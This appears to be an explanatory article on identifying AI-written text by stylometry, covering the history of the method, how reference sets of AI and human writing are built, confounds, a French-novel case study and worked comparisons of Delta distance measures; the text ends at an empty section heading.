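# Attributing Text to AI by Stylistic Similarity to Known AI Writing

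## What does it mean to attribute a text to AI by similarity?

Stylometry is the measurement of writing style by counting features such as common words. Scholars have mostly applied it to anonymous and disputed texts, comparing each one with writings whose author they already knew. The same comparison can serve a newer purpose, which is to judge whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. (A language model is the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. It produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word.)

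To attribute a text to AI by similarity, an investigator first collects two reference sets, one of texts known to come from language models and one of texts known to come from people. The investigator then builds a profile of each set by counting how often each of perhaps a hundred common words, such as "the" and "of", appears per thousand words. The text in doubt, called the questioned text, gets a profile from the same word list. The investigator calculates its distance from the AI and human profiles and names the nearer set as the likely source.

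Investigators differ on whether to pool the texts in a set. Pooling evens out the quirks of single texts, and *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2023) notes that it can make up for texts being short. But a pooled AI profile averages over models that may write quite differently from one another, so it may not resemble any real text. The alternative, called the nearest-neighbour rule, is to keep every reference text separate and give the questioned text the label of the closest one. *A Survey of Modern Authorship Attribution Methods* (Stamatatos, 2008) points out that a single closest text is a noisy guide. A vote among the several closest can reduce the noise.

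### From the Federalist Papers to ChatGPT

The modern form of attribution by similarity comes from a dispute over *The Federalist*, 77 anonymous newspaper essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published in 1787 and 1788 to urge New York to ratify the US Constitution. Hamilton and Madison both claimed to have written the same twelve. *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (Mosteller and Wallace, 1963) compared those twelve with 48 papers known to be by Hamilton and 50 by Madison. Sentence length did not help, since an earlier count had put Hamilton's average at 34.55 words and Madison's at 34.59. The word "upon" was much more useful, because Hamilton used it about three times per thousand words and Madison about once per six thousand. In the simplest form of attribution by similarity, which would use that word alone, a 2,000-word essay with six uses of "upon" looks like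 Hamilton's and one with none looks like Madison's.

For the main analysis, Mosteller and Wallace took 30 words, calculated how much better Madison's habits explained each word's count than Hamilton's did, and added up the results. The totals favoured Madison for all twelve disputed essays. Even in the weakest case, No. 55, the odds were about 80 to 1 in his favour after being adjusted downward for approximations. Their book followed in 1964, and Stamatatos considers it the most influential work in the field.

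Mosteller and Wallace calculated odds between two named men. In 2002, the literary scholar John Burrows introduced Delta, a general-purpose distance that rescales word frequencies so that "the" doesn't dominate, then averages the differences between two profiles across the most common words. A distance can rank any number of candidates, which makes it useful even when its top choice is wrong. Stamatatos reports that on short texts, the true author was usually among Delta's first five candidates.

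Researchers applied stylometry to machine-generated text well before ChatGPT. *Assessing the Stylistic Properties of Neurally Generated Text in Authorship Attribution* (2017) describes experiments with generated Latin, partly to find out whether it could serve as extra reference material for authors who left little writing. By 2021 researchers were trying to detect GPT-3's output by its measurable features, and further stylometric studies of GPT-3 and newer models followed in 2023. *GPT-3 vs. Delta. Applying stylometry to large language models* uses a variant of Delta to compare the books of ten English novelists, including Dickens, George Eliot and H. G. Wells, with imitations by four versions of GPT-3. *Distinguishing ChatGPT(-3.5, -4)-generated and human-written papers through Japanese stylometric analysis* (Zaitsu and Jin, 2023) compares 72 academic papers with 144 texts that GPT-3.5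 and GPT-4 generated from the papers' titles. *Neural Authorship Attribution* (Kumarage and Liu, 2023) tries to trace texts to the particular model that produced them.

### Why the commonest words

Nearly all of this work relies on function words (articles, prepositions, conjunctions, pronouns and auxiliary verbs), which hold a sentence together and mean little on their own. Kestemont (2014), in *Function Words in Authorship Attribution*, collects the reasons for this choice. All writers of a language in a given period use the same small stock of function words, so any two texts can be compared. The words are also so frequent that a text of modest length gives a usable count; by one estimate he cites, less than 0.04 per cent of our vocabulary accounts for over half the words we speak. They also depend little on subject. Mosteller and Wallace found that the rate of "war" varied widely within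 each man's own papers, as expected of a word tied to particular subjects, and they excluded such words.

Kestemont's remaining reason is that writers seem not to control these words consciously, though he admits that the support for this is thin. In the best-known demonstration, people count the letter "f" in a short sentence, and most overlook the ones in "of". But these people are reading, and writers may well pay more attention.

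The idea of conscious control does not obviously apply to a language model, but we can test whether a model told to imitate a writer gets the common words right. GPT-3 generally failed to do so. Its imitations of Dickens were full of his characters and nearly repeated the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, yet the common-word comparison matched only 16.8 per cent of all its imitations to the right novelist, against 83.5 per cent of genuine extracts. According to Kestemont, human forgers have the same weakness, because they copy the rare and striking features first. GPT-3 is an old model, though, and newer ones may do better.

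Function words can also vary with context. Mosteller and Wallace called pronouns and auxiliary verbs "dangerously contextual" and wanted investigators to check the other function words too. Wang cites a study of two Greek newspaper writers in which four of ten frequent function words shifted with the topic. Many stylometrists delete personal pronouns before counting, because a switch from first-person to third-person narration changes their frequencies so much. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) notes that there is no agreed list of which words to keep. The usual shortcut is to take the most frequent words in the texts being compared, often the top 100 or 200. Stamatatos warns that past the first few hundred, most words are nouns, verbs and adjectives, some of which bring the subject matter back in.

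### Human or AI, which model, same author

Attributing a text to AI by similarity can mean asking whether a human or a machine wrote it, which model produced it, or whether it has the same source as another text. An answer to one question does not settle the others. Uchendu, Le and colleagues stated all three formally in *Authorship Attribution for Neural Text Generation* (2020). They gave the same 1,066 news headlines to each of eight language models and compared the results with the journalists' own articles. They used neural networks trained for the purpose, but the same questions apply when attribution relies on a measure of stylistic distance.

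Neither "human" nor "AI" is a single author, so deciding between them differs from ordinary authorship attribution, which chooses the likeliest author from a list. Mosteller and Wallace could compare the disputed Federalist papers with Madison's own writing, whereas a general human reference set will seldom contain anything by the person who may have written the questioned text. The comparison can only work if people, despite their differences, share some habits that language models lack, or if models share some that people lack. It also has no natural category for a text that a person drafted and a model rewrote.

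Identifying which model wrote a text is closer to the classic case, because an investigator can have each model produce as many samples as the comparison needs. Even so, *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts* (2025) describes research on this question as limited compared with research on detection. The difficulty is that a nearest-match rule always picks someone from the list of candidates, even when the true author isn't on it. When ChatGPT wrote as Dickens in the GPT-3 study, its text fell close to that of Ouida, a popular Victorian novelist, and an investigator with only novelists on the list might have credited her with it. New models appear often enough that any list soon has gaps. To handle this, some systems Wang describes allow the answer "none of the candidates".

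Authorship verification is the task of deciding whether two texts, or a text and a body of work, have the same author, without a list of candidates. A teacher who compares an essay with a student's earlier essays is doing verification. If the styles differ, that is some evidence that the student did not write the essay, or wrote it in unusual circumstances. It is hardly evidence of AI in particular, since an essay written by a friend would differ too.

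### Other ways of detecting AI text

Similarity to known AI writing is one approach among several, and people often run them together.

Some detectors score how predictable a text is. A language model assigns each word a probability based on the words before it, and the detector treats a long run of highly probable words as a sign of machine origin, since language models tend to pick such words. This score depends on word order, whereas a profile of word frequencies would stay the same if someone shuffled the text. The score also requires no collection of AI writing, apart from any texts the developers use to set the cutoff.

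A trained detector, such as Pangram or GPTZero, is a classifier that its developers have fitted to many texts labelled as human or AI. For example, Uchendu and colleagues tested a detector that adds an extra layer to a language model called RoBERTa and was trained on human text and the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The training determines which features count and how much. With a plain distance measure, the investigator fixes the word list beforehand, and no training on human and AI examples adjusts the weight of each word. This presumably makes the method less powerful, but a reader can see which words produced the result, which nobody can do directly from the weights of a neural network. In the GPT-3 study, the words that distinguished the machine's texts from the novels turned out to be ones it used too little, including "might" and, for the most advanced version, also "not"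 and "should".

A watermark is a faint statistical pattern that a model's developer builds into the model's word choices as it generates text. The pattern follows a secret rule, and anyone who has the rule can later test for the pattern without considering style. The test works only on text from models whose developers added a watermark, and heavy rewriting can remove the pattern.

Of these approaches, the trained detector is most like similarity, because both depend on collections of labelled text and inherit any peculiarities in those collections.

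### The assumption underneath

Attributing a text to the nearer set is sound only if the AI set and the human set differ in nothing but who wrote them. If, for example, the AI texts are all essays and the human texts are all diaries, the sets will differ in genre as well. Essays and diaries use "I", "was" and "the" at different rates whoever writes them, so an essay by a person may well be nearer to the AI set, and the procedure will wrongly attribute it to AI with no sign of the error. A difference other than authorship that could explain the measured distance is called a confound.

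Text length and topic can confound comparisons of style. Iakovlev and Littvay (2026), in *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry*, studied reports by analysts at the Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for members of the US Congress. Two analysts could appear to have different styles because one wrote long reports and the other short ones. When Iakovlev and Littvay mixed the formats, a single analyst's reports sometimes split into several clusters. Wang gives the example of a writer whose known texts are about theatre. The letter pair "th" becomes too common in that writer's profile, which makes other people's texts about theatre look more similar to it.

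If the reference sets match each other but the questioned text is of another kind, it will lie far from both, which weakens the comparison without necessarily biasing it. If the reference sets differ from each other, the comparison is biased. Wang's premises cover the first mismatch, saying that the questioned text should roughly match the reference writings in topic, genre, register (the manner of writing that goes with a situation) and time. Stamatatos is concerned with the texts by different candidates, and wants a test collection to hold genre and topic constant, and ideally the writers' age, education and nationality as well, so that authorship is the main remaining difference between the texts.

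*The Federalist* came unusually close to that ideal, because two men were writing the same kind of essay on the same theme in the same months. Zaitsu and Jin approached it deliberately by having the models write from the titles of the human papers. Someone with a single suspicious text and whatever AI and human writing is available is in a much worse position, partly because the easiest way to be sure a text is human is to show that it appeared before late 2022, when ChatGPT was released to the public. A human set chosen this way differs from the AI set in date as well as in who wrote it.

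## How is a reference set of AI writing built?

Most people who build a pair of reference sets, one human and one AI, start with existing human texts and have language models write counterparts, because an investigator can generate AI text on demand. They must choose the models, prompts, amount of text and cleaning method, and each choice can change the word frequencies in the AI profile.

### Models and versions

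Much of the research on AI writing describes one old model. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025) surveys 44 studies, 25 of which used GPT-3.5, the model behind the original free version of ChatGPT. A profile built from GPT-3.5 is probably a poor guide to what models write now. In *Beyond "AI Language"*, Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) compared essays that six models had written for an earlier corpus, mostly in 2024, with essays that six other models wrote from the same prompts in 2026. In the essays about health misinformation, they counted the 150 most common words and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of texts varies most. The main direction accounted for 37.6 per cent of the variation and separated all six earlier models from five of the six later ones. The exception, Mistral-Nemo, dates from mid-2024,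 so it arguably belongs with the older group.

Models of the same age differ too. In the 2026 essays, Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 30,600 contractions per million words and GPT-5.4 Mini about 1,200.

The choice of models also affects how far apart the human and AI sets appear to be. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) trained a simple classifier on 14 measures of style. It separated human from AI text with 92 to 99 per cent accuracy for seven of their eight main models, but only 79 per cent for the eighth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Accuracy was 82 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and 79 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini, which they tested separately. Leaving out those three models would make AI text seem easier to distinguish from human text than it is.

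The builders of a reference set also choose between base models, which continue a text, and instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) found that the base versions of Meta's Llama 3 used most grammatical features at roughly human rates, while the instruction-tuned versions strayed much further from those rates. Chatbots run on instruction-tuned models, so a reference set full of base-model text would make AI writing look more human than the kind a reader is likely to see.

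Some models are no longer available to sample. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, built English and Czech collections with 13 models and prioritized those available only through a company's online service, because companies withdraw or alter such models. They missed the original GPT-3 and think it is probably lost for good. An investigator with a suspicious text from 2021 has to rely on GPT-3 samples that somebody saved at the time. Milička and colleagues recorded the exact version name and generation date for each part of their collections, so others know what they are comparing a text with.

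### Prompts and settings

Only nine of the 44 studies that Terčon and Dobrovoljc surveyed used more than one prompt, and three did not report their prompt. Yet changing the prompt can alter a model's style as much as changing the model's version. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), Milička, Marklová and Cvrček gave GPT-3.5 either a one-line instruction to continue a text or ChatGPT's own long system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. They compared the results on six scales of style, such as how narrative or conversational the texts were. With the long prompt, GPT-3.5's style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with the short prompt. A researcher who sends bare prompts through an API may therefore collect text rather different from what ChatGPT's users see.

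Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, seems to matter less. Milička and colleagues found that it had no systematic effect on their scales. When Shan and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 1.0 for one Llama model, their classifier's accuracy fell only from 82.2 to 79.5 per cent.

### How much text

Word frequencies are unreliable in short texts. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), whose texts average 244 words, relies mainly on short sequences of letters because Burrows's Delta generally suits short texts less well. Rudnicka and Juzek instead joined essays into samples of 10,000 words. Two fresh runs of the model Mistral 7B, with different random starting points, then fell in almost the same place. But each sample held between eight and thirty-odd essays, so we can infer little from this consistency about where a single 300-word essay would fall.

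Models also miss the length they are asked for. Milička and colleagues requested at least 5,000 words each time, knowing that output limits would cut many texts off earlier, and many stopped well before the limit. From the same 500 English starting passages, at the same temperature, GPT-4 produced about 313,000 words and Gemini 2.0 Flash about 1.2 million. Pooling all of these texts into one AI profile would give Gemini almost four times the weight of GPT-4. Cutting every text to a common length avoids this. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) trimmed the human and AI passages to about 100 words, beginning and ending at complete sentences.

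### Cleaning

Chat models tend to add remarks such as "Certainly! Here is a continuation in a similar style" before or after the text they were asked to write. If these remarks stay in the reference set, they become part of the profile. Reinhart and colleagues found that one small Llama model used the word "continuation" 52 times as often as people did, and traced some of this to opening lines they had not removed. Base models can get stuck in a loop, and one document in the same study repeated the name "Deborah" 308 times.

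Punctuation can cause subtler errors. Rudnicka and Juzek found that their models wrote apostrophes with as many as eight different characters, so an ordinary search missed many contractions. Their word-counting software also split "don't" at the apostrophe and counted "t" as a word, and "t" then appeared among the words that distinguished the 2026 models. This reflected a real increase in contractions, but a difference in how two websites store apostrophes could as easily have produced the same result. An investigator therefore has to strip or standardise the same things in the AI texts, the human texts and the questioned text.

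Cleaning can also remove too much. When a model replaced the requested continuation with a tamer story, Milička and colleagues kept the story because the tendency to do this is part of the model's behaviour. They published the raw output alongside the cleaned version so that others could make different choices.

### The human texts opposite

Milička and colleagues took their English human texts from BE21, a collection of British English from before 2021, so people probably wrote all of it. For Czech, they left out translations, since some might have been done by machine, and took only one passage from each source so that no work counted twice. Shan and colleagues balanced their Wikipedia articles between short and long prompts, because text length affects measures such as vocabulary variety. They also balanced their Reddit answers across the writing voices attached to them, such as casual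 and expert.

### Five ways to match the two sets

There are five common ways to produce AI counterparts to human texts, and they control for different things.

| Design | The same on both sides | Free to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt for both | Task and broad subject | Content, tone, length, intended readers, often date |
| Generation from a title | Topic and nominal genre | Argument, evidence, structure |
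| Continuation of a human passage | Topic, genre and situation; the model also sees a sample of the style | What comes next, and how much of the style carries over |
| Summary, then regeneration | Plot or argument, as far as the summary preserves it | Wording, pacing, dialogue |
| Imitation from examples | The target style, as far as the model can copy it | Subject, unless the investigator also sets it |

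One way to build a reference set is to have models write from the same prompts as people. For fiction, researchers often use a Reddit forum where people post story ideas and others write the stories. In *The Deontic Gap* (2026), 150 of these ideas yielded 67,202 words of AI fiction to compare with 65,709 words by people. James O'Sullivan's 2025 comparison of human and machine stories also uses the same prompts for both. The two sets can still differ in how the stories were selected. The human stories in the collection that Shan and colleagues used were the forum's top-voted answers, so readers had already picked the ones they liked, but nobody had done the same for the models' stories.

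Zaitsu and Jin generated their AI texts from the titles of psychology papers and kept every text, human and AI, to about 1,000 characters. This controls for topic and length. However, the human texts were extracts from full-length papers that reported research, while the model had to fit a whole paper into 1,000 characters with no research to report. Some of the difference in style might therefore come from comparing extracts with very short complete papers.

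**Continuation.** Reinhart and colleagues began with 12,000 English texts in six genres, from podcast transcripts to academic articles. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each text, gave the first to six models, and asked for 500 more words in the same style. They then compared the output with the second human passage. This is the right comparison because human style also changes within a text. In the benchmark by Milička and colleagues, the later parts of the English texts were on average less conversational than the openings. According to the prompt reproduced in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), Reinhart and colleagues also told the models that the text need not end there, presumably to keep them from adding a conclusion. Some models refused or gave unusable answers, which left 8,290 texts with a full set of continuations.

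Some models take on the style of the passage they continue more than others. In *Be Sure to Use the Same Writing Style* (2025), researchers at New York University had several models continue fan fiction, then scored pairs of texts with a program trained to recognise when two texts share a human author. Pairs of stories by one person scored about 0.8 on average. GPT-2's continuations scored somewhat lower against their source stories, and GPT-3.5's scored much lower. But GPT-3.5's continuations scored high against one another, even when they continued different people's stories. So a reference set built from GPT-2 continuations would keep much of the human authors' style, while one built from GPT-3.5 continuations would mostly have GPT-3.5's own style.

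In **summary-then-regeneration**, a model summarizes the human text and then writes a new one from the summary alone. This prevents it from copying the original wording, but the summary also loses things that shape style, such as how much of a scene is dialogue. The French study below uses this design.

**Imitation from examples.** Here the investigator tries to hold style constant by having models imitate people's writing. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models imitated individual people's reviews, but the imitations still formed a separate cluster for each model. The German corpus in *Represented but misread* (2026) includes AI messages matched to students' own style, as well as versions revised after students pointed out what still sounded like AI. These texts can help show when a method fails, but they would not represent ordinary AI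 writing well, since few people take that much trouble.

The more closely the AI texts match their human counterparts, the more safely an investigator can attribute the remaining differences to authorship, but the less the AI set may resemble what people usually get from a chatbot. When Reinhart and colleagues applied classifiers trained on their continuations to scientific abstracts that GPT-3.5 had written from titles, accuracy fell sharply, and classifiers trained on base-model text did no better than chance. The model, the genre and the prompting method had all changed, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them. An investigator who doesn't know which model or prompt produced a questioned text faces all three changes at once.

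### A worked case: French novels and their AI retellings

In *Stylometric Approach to AI-generated Texts*, Pawłowski and Walkowiak (2026) took 744 passages of 15,000 to 20,000 characters from French-language novels by European and African writers, about ten from each novel. They chose twentieth-century fiction over older classics because they expected models to write better in more recent French. Five models (two from OpenAI, two from Cohere and one from DeepSeek) summarised each passage in 500 words, then turned the summary into a story of roughly 2,560 words in the style of the named author. This produced 3,255 AI texts instead of the planned 3,720 because some requests to the models got no response.

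Pawłowski and Walkowiak described each text by the frequencies of its most frequent words, giving less weight to words that occur in most of the texts. They then labelled it human or AI by a vote among its five nearest neighbours. With the 100 most frequent words, the labels were correct 96.85 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell with more words, to 88.8 per cent at 5,000.

Since 3,255 of the 3,999 texts were AI, a program that always answered "AI" would be right 81.4 per cent of the time. With only the five most frequent words, the method scored 82.7 per cent, which is barely better. With 100 words it made about 126 errors, a real improvement on the 744 that the constant answer would make. But overall accuracy doesn't show how many of those errors were human passages labelled as AI. The share of human passages mislabelled could be anywhere from zero to 17 per cent. Because there were more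 than four AI texts for every human one, a vote among neighbours probably leans towards "AI", which makes the higher end of that range harder to dismiss.

Each novel supplied about ten passages, and Pawłowski and Walkowiak describe no rule that kept passages from the same book out of the vote. A passage from a novel by Céline could have had five other passages from that novel as its neighbours, all labelled human. The answer would be correct, but it would only show that the passage resembled the rest of its own book, which an investigator with a questioned text rarely has. *Represented but misread* guards against this by keeping each human original and everything derived from it together when the researchers divide texts for testing. The equivalent for the French corpus would be to test each passage against a reference set without that novel and all its AI retellings, or better still without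 anything connected with that novelist. The score might not fall much, because the human passages formed a single compact cluster when Pawłowski and Walkowiak mapped the texts by their 100 most common words, but nobody can tell without running the test.

The same doubt applies to their claim that human authors are more consistent than models. They measured the distance from each text to its nearest neighbour by the same novelist and from the same source. Human texts had the shortest distances, averaging 0.366 with 500 words, against 0.384 to 0.486 for the models. But a human passage's nearest neighbour could come from a few pages away in the same novel, with the same narrator, whereas the models wrote each retelling separately.

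Pawłowski and Walkowiak also tried to match each text to one of 22 novelists, counting an AI text as correct if it was matched to the novelist it imitated. With a list of 100 words, they matched 73 per cent of the human passages and 29 per cent of the AI ones correctly. Accuracy peaked at 89.5 per cent for human passages with 4,000 words, and reached 86 per cent for AI texts with 5,000. Lists that long include words that reflect subject matter, and names and places could pass from the novel into the summary and then into the retelling. The method was probably matching texts by story at least as much as by style. This would also explain why accuracy at telling the individual models and human writers apart fell from 82 to 42 per cent as the list grew from 100 to 5,000 words, since five models retelling one episode share its vocabulary.

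Date is another uncontrolled difference. Céline, Bernanos and Aragon wrote many decades before these models were trained, so some of the distance between the human and AI texts may reflect changes in French over time. The corpus also includes Scholastique Mukasonga, who published her first book in 2006, so one could check whether the newer novels are closer to the AI texts than the older ones are.

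Pawłowski and Walkowiak accidentally found that their prompting procedure had split their AI texts into two stylistic groups. On a map based on the 100 most common words, the human texts formed one cluster, but the AI texts formed two of unequal size. The novelists' gender, the year of publication, the genre and the split between Europe and Africa did not explain the two clusters. Models rarely reached the requested length at the first attempt, so in many cases the researchers had sent a follow-up prompt asking for a longer story, which the models wrote from both the summary and their own first draft. Stories from the first prompt made up one cluster, and stories from the follow-up made up the other.

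The follow-up prompt asked only for a longer story, without mentioning style, but it changed the use of the most common words enough to split each model's output into two clusters. A questioned text produced with a single prompt might lie close to one cluster and far from the other, and an average of both could fall in the gap between them. If the researchers had lengthened every story, they would have seen one AI cluster and had no sign that part of the "AI style" came from the follow-up prompt. An investigator who needs long texts can reduce this risk by asking for more text than necessary in a single prompt and trimming the result, or by labelling each text with the number of prompts used and checking whether the labels predict where it falls.

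## How is stylistic distance measured, and does the choice matter?

Once the AI and human reference sets are ready, an investigator has to turn word counts into distances. Most stylometrists start with Burrows's Delta, which needs only a word list, a collection of texts and three steps of arithmetic. Many alternatives compare the same word frequencies differently, which alone can change the answer.

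### Burrows's Delta, step by step

The calculation begins with relative frequencies. If a 600-word text contains "the" 36 times, the frequency is 6.0 per 100 words, which the investigator can compare with the frequency in a text of any length.

Raw frequencies would give the commonest words far too much influence. The rate of "the" can easily differ by one or two per 100 words between texts, while the rate of "might" can differ only by a small fraction of that. Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution*, found that when they compared novels by raw frequency, words beyond the hundredth on the list had almost no effect. Burrows therefore converted every frequency into a z-score:

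z = (f − μ) / σ

Here f is the word's frequency in one text, μ is its average frequency across the collection, and σ is its standard deviation, which measures how much the frequency varies from text to text. A z-score of 2 means that the word's frequency in the text is two standard deviations above average, whether the word is common, like "the", or less common, like "might".

The last step is to take the difference between the two texts' z-scores for each word, ignore its sign, and average over the list:

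Δ(Q, R) = (1/n) Σ |z(Q) − z(R)|

Q is the questioned text, R is a reference text or profile, and Σ means a sum over the n words on the list. Without the absolute value, using "of" too often would cancel out using "but" too rarely. Stein and Argamon, in *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta*, compare the result to walking distance in Manhattan, where a pedestrian has to follow the street grid.

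Burrows introduced Delta with the 150 most frequent words in verse by 25 English poets of the Restoration period. Hoover's *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'* recounts that Burrows then tried it on 32 long poems, half of them by poets outside that group. Delta identified the author of 15 poems and correctly placed another 15 outside the group. In Hoover's own tests on American novels, Delta picked the right author for up to 19 of 20 novels, but some of those novels had higher Deltas than novels by writers who were not among the candidates. So Delta was better at ranking the candidates than at showing that none of them was the author. For AI attribution, this means that a text can be nearer to the AI set than to the human set without being especially near to either.

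### How other texts in the collection change the answer

Writing out the difference between two z-scores shows which parts of the collection matter:

z(Q) − z(R) = (f(Q) − μ)/σ − (f(R) − μ)/σ = (f(Q) − f(R))/σ

Because the average μ cancels, as Stein and Argamon note, Burrows's Delta takes the difference in each word's frequency between two texts and divides it by how much that word's frequency varies across the collection (σ). Words that vary little get the most weight. But σ is calculated from every text in the collection, including texts that have nothing to do with the two being compared.

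Consider an invented example with three words, in uses per 100 words:

| Word | Questioned text | AI profile | Human profile | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 6.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| and | 3.0 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| I | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

For the AI profile, the three differences are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. Dividing each by its standard deviation gives 0.5, 1.0 and 0.1, which average 0.53. For the human profile, the same steps give 1.0, 0.125 and 0.75, which average 0.63, so the questioned text is closer to the AI profile.

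Now suppose the collection also held some background texts, such as folk tales that join many clauses with "and", and the investigator removes them. The standard deviation of "and" falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The gap in "and" between the questioned text and the AI profile now counts twice as much, and Delta becomes 0.87 to AI and 0.67 to human. The attribution changes from AI to human, although the words in the questioned text and both profiles are the same as before.

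A single standard deviation has far more influence in a list of three words than in a real list of several hundred. But changing the mix of texts usually changes many standard deviations at once, and a longer list doesn't average this away. For example, adding letters and dialogue to a collection of essays makes "I", "you", "me" and most contractions more variable, so they all lose weight. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, warn that the other texts in the collection affect even a direct comparison of Tolstoy with Dostoevsky. They suggest that restricting the collection to the authors in question, or to one period or genre, may help.

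### Other ways to compare the same profiles

Euclidean Delta measures the straight line between two profiles instead of the walk along the grid:

D(Q, R) = √ Σ (z(Q) − z(R))²

Squaring makes large gaps count disproportionately, so two texts must be alike on nearly every word to come out close. In the example with the smaller standard deviation, "and" accounts for 77 per cent of the Burrows's Delta between the questioned text and the AI profile, and 94 per cent of the squared Euclidean distance. The average μ cancels in the squared distance too.

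Cosine Delta, which Smith and Aldridge proposed in 2011, depends on the angle between two profiles. Each profile is a list of z-scores, and the list can be pictured as an arrow drawn from a point that stands for the average text:

D(Q, R) = 1 − Σ z(Q) z(R) / (L(Q) × L(R))

L is the length of an arrow, the square root of the sum of its squared z-scores. The distance runs from 0, for arrows that point the same way, to 2, for arrows that point in opposite directions. If one text departs from the average in the same pattern as another but twice as strongly, the Cosine Delta between them is zero. Pronin and Kazartsev show that a word brings two texts closer if both overuse it or both underuse it, and drives them apart if one overuses it and the other underuses it. A word adds nothing if either text uses it at exactly the average rate, even if both do.

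Cosine Delta depends on the collection's averages because it multiplies z-scores, whereas Burrows's Delta subtracts them and the averages cancel. Suppose the collection in the example has equal numbers of AI and human texts, and each profile is the average of its own texts. The collection's averages then lie halfway between the profiles, at 5.75 for "the", 3.35 for "and" and 1.65 for "I". With the original standard deviations, Cosine Delta is 0.87 to AI and 1.13 to human. If there are four AI texts for every human one, roughly the ratio in Pawłowski and Walkowiak's French corpus, the averages shift towards the AI profile, to 6.20, 3.62 and 1.14. Even if the standard deviations stay the same, the distances become 1.67 to AI and 0.33 to human, so the human profile is now the closer one. Burrows's Delta is 0.53 to AI and 0.63 to human in both cases.

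The flip happens because Cosine Delta measures angles from the collection's average. When the collection holds only the two reference sets, their pooled profiles lie in exactly opposite directions from that average, and the questioned text gets the label of whichever side it falls on. As AI texts accumulate, the average moves closer to the AI profile, and more questioned texts fall on the human side. AI text is easy to generate, so this imbalance can easily arise by accident. Calculating the average from equal numbers of AI and human texts removes it.

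Pronin and Kazartsev add two measures that leave out the subtraction of the average and keep only the division by σ. Jensen–Shannon Delta turns each profile into shares that add up to 1:

ρ = (f/σ) / Σ (f/σ)

It then compares both profiles with a midpoint, m = (ρ(Q) + ρ(R)) / 2:

D(Q, R) = ½ Σ ρ(Q) log₂(ρ(Q)/m) + ½ Σ ρ(R) log₂(ρ(R)/m)

The distance is small when each word makes up a similar share of both profiles. Because the logarithm depends on ratios, a word whose share rises from 1 to 2 per cent adds much more to the distance than one whose share rises from 50 to 51 per cent. A text may never use some words, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so Pronin and Kazartsev add a tiny amount to every entry.

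Rank-Turbulence Delta discards the sizes altogether and keeps the order. It ranks the words in each text from the highest value of f/σ (or of z) to the lowest and compares the ranks, r:

D(Q, R) = (1/N) × ((α + 1)/α) × Σ |1/r(Q)^α − 1/r(R)^α|^(1/(α + 1))

N is a scaling factor that keeps the result between 0 and 1, and the investigator chooses α, which sets how much the top of the ranking matters. With α at 1, a word that drops from first place to second adds ten times as much to the distance as one that drops from 100th to 200th. That ratio is only 1.4 with α at 1/12, and 46 with α at 5. Pronin and Kazartsev got their best results at low values, where words of medium frequency still have some influence.

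All five measures can be run on the invented example, first with the standard deviation of "and" at 0.8, then at 0.4. For Cosine Delta, the collection has equal numbers of AI and human texts.

| Measure | To AI, 0.8 | To human, 0.8 | To AI, 0.4 | To human, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burrows's Delta | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Euclidean Delta | 1.12 | 1.26 | 2.06 | 1.27 |
| Cosine Delta | 0.87 | 1.13 | 1.48 | 0.52 |
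| Jensen–Shannon Delta | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| Rank-Turbulence Delta | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Burrows's, Euclidean and Cosine Delta all switch from AI to human. Jensen–Shannon Delta favours AI both times, mainly because the share of "I" in the questioned text's profile (5 per cent at first) is much closer to its share in the AI profile (3 per cent) than in the human one (13 per cent). Rank-Turbulence Delta is zero throughout because all three profiles rank the words in the same order. On a list of several hundred words, hardly any two texts would have the same order, so the distance would rarely be zero.

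### Why the pattern matters more than its strength

Cosine Delta usually groups novels by author better than Burrows's Delta does, and Evert and colleagues traced the advantage to normalisation, which rescales each profile to a length of 1. Euclidean distance between normalised profiles ranks texts exactly as the angle used by Cosine Delta does, so those two measures differ only in this step. When Evert and colleagues normalised the profiles before calculating Burrows's Delta, it also grouped the novels about as well as Cosine Delta did.

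They suggested that an author's style lies in which words the author overuses and underuses, and that the strength of this pattern varies from book to book. Among the German novels in their collection, one by Gustav Freytag departed from the average much more strongly than his other two, and the same was true of one by Friedrich Spielhagen. Without normalisation, such a book can seem far from its author's other work even if it has the same habits in exaggerated form.

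Normalisation might instead help only because it shrinks a few extreme z-scores that spoil the unnormalised measures. In follow-up experiments two years later, the group tested both explanations. Capping every z-score at plus or minus 2 helped considerably, but less than normalisation did. To test whether the pattern of deviations matters more than their size, they replaced each z-score with +1 if the author used the word clearly more than average, −1 if clearly less, and 0 otherwise. These profiles grouped the novels almost as well as normalised ones, although they kept almost no information about the size of each deviation.

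This may carry over to AI text. If changing the prompt makes a model's habits stronger or weaker without changing which habits it has, normalisation would still group its texts together. If the prompt changes the habits themselves, as the follow-up prompt in the French study seems to have done, normalisation would not help.

### How many words to count

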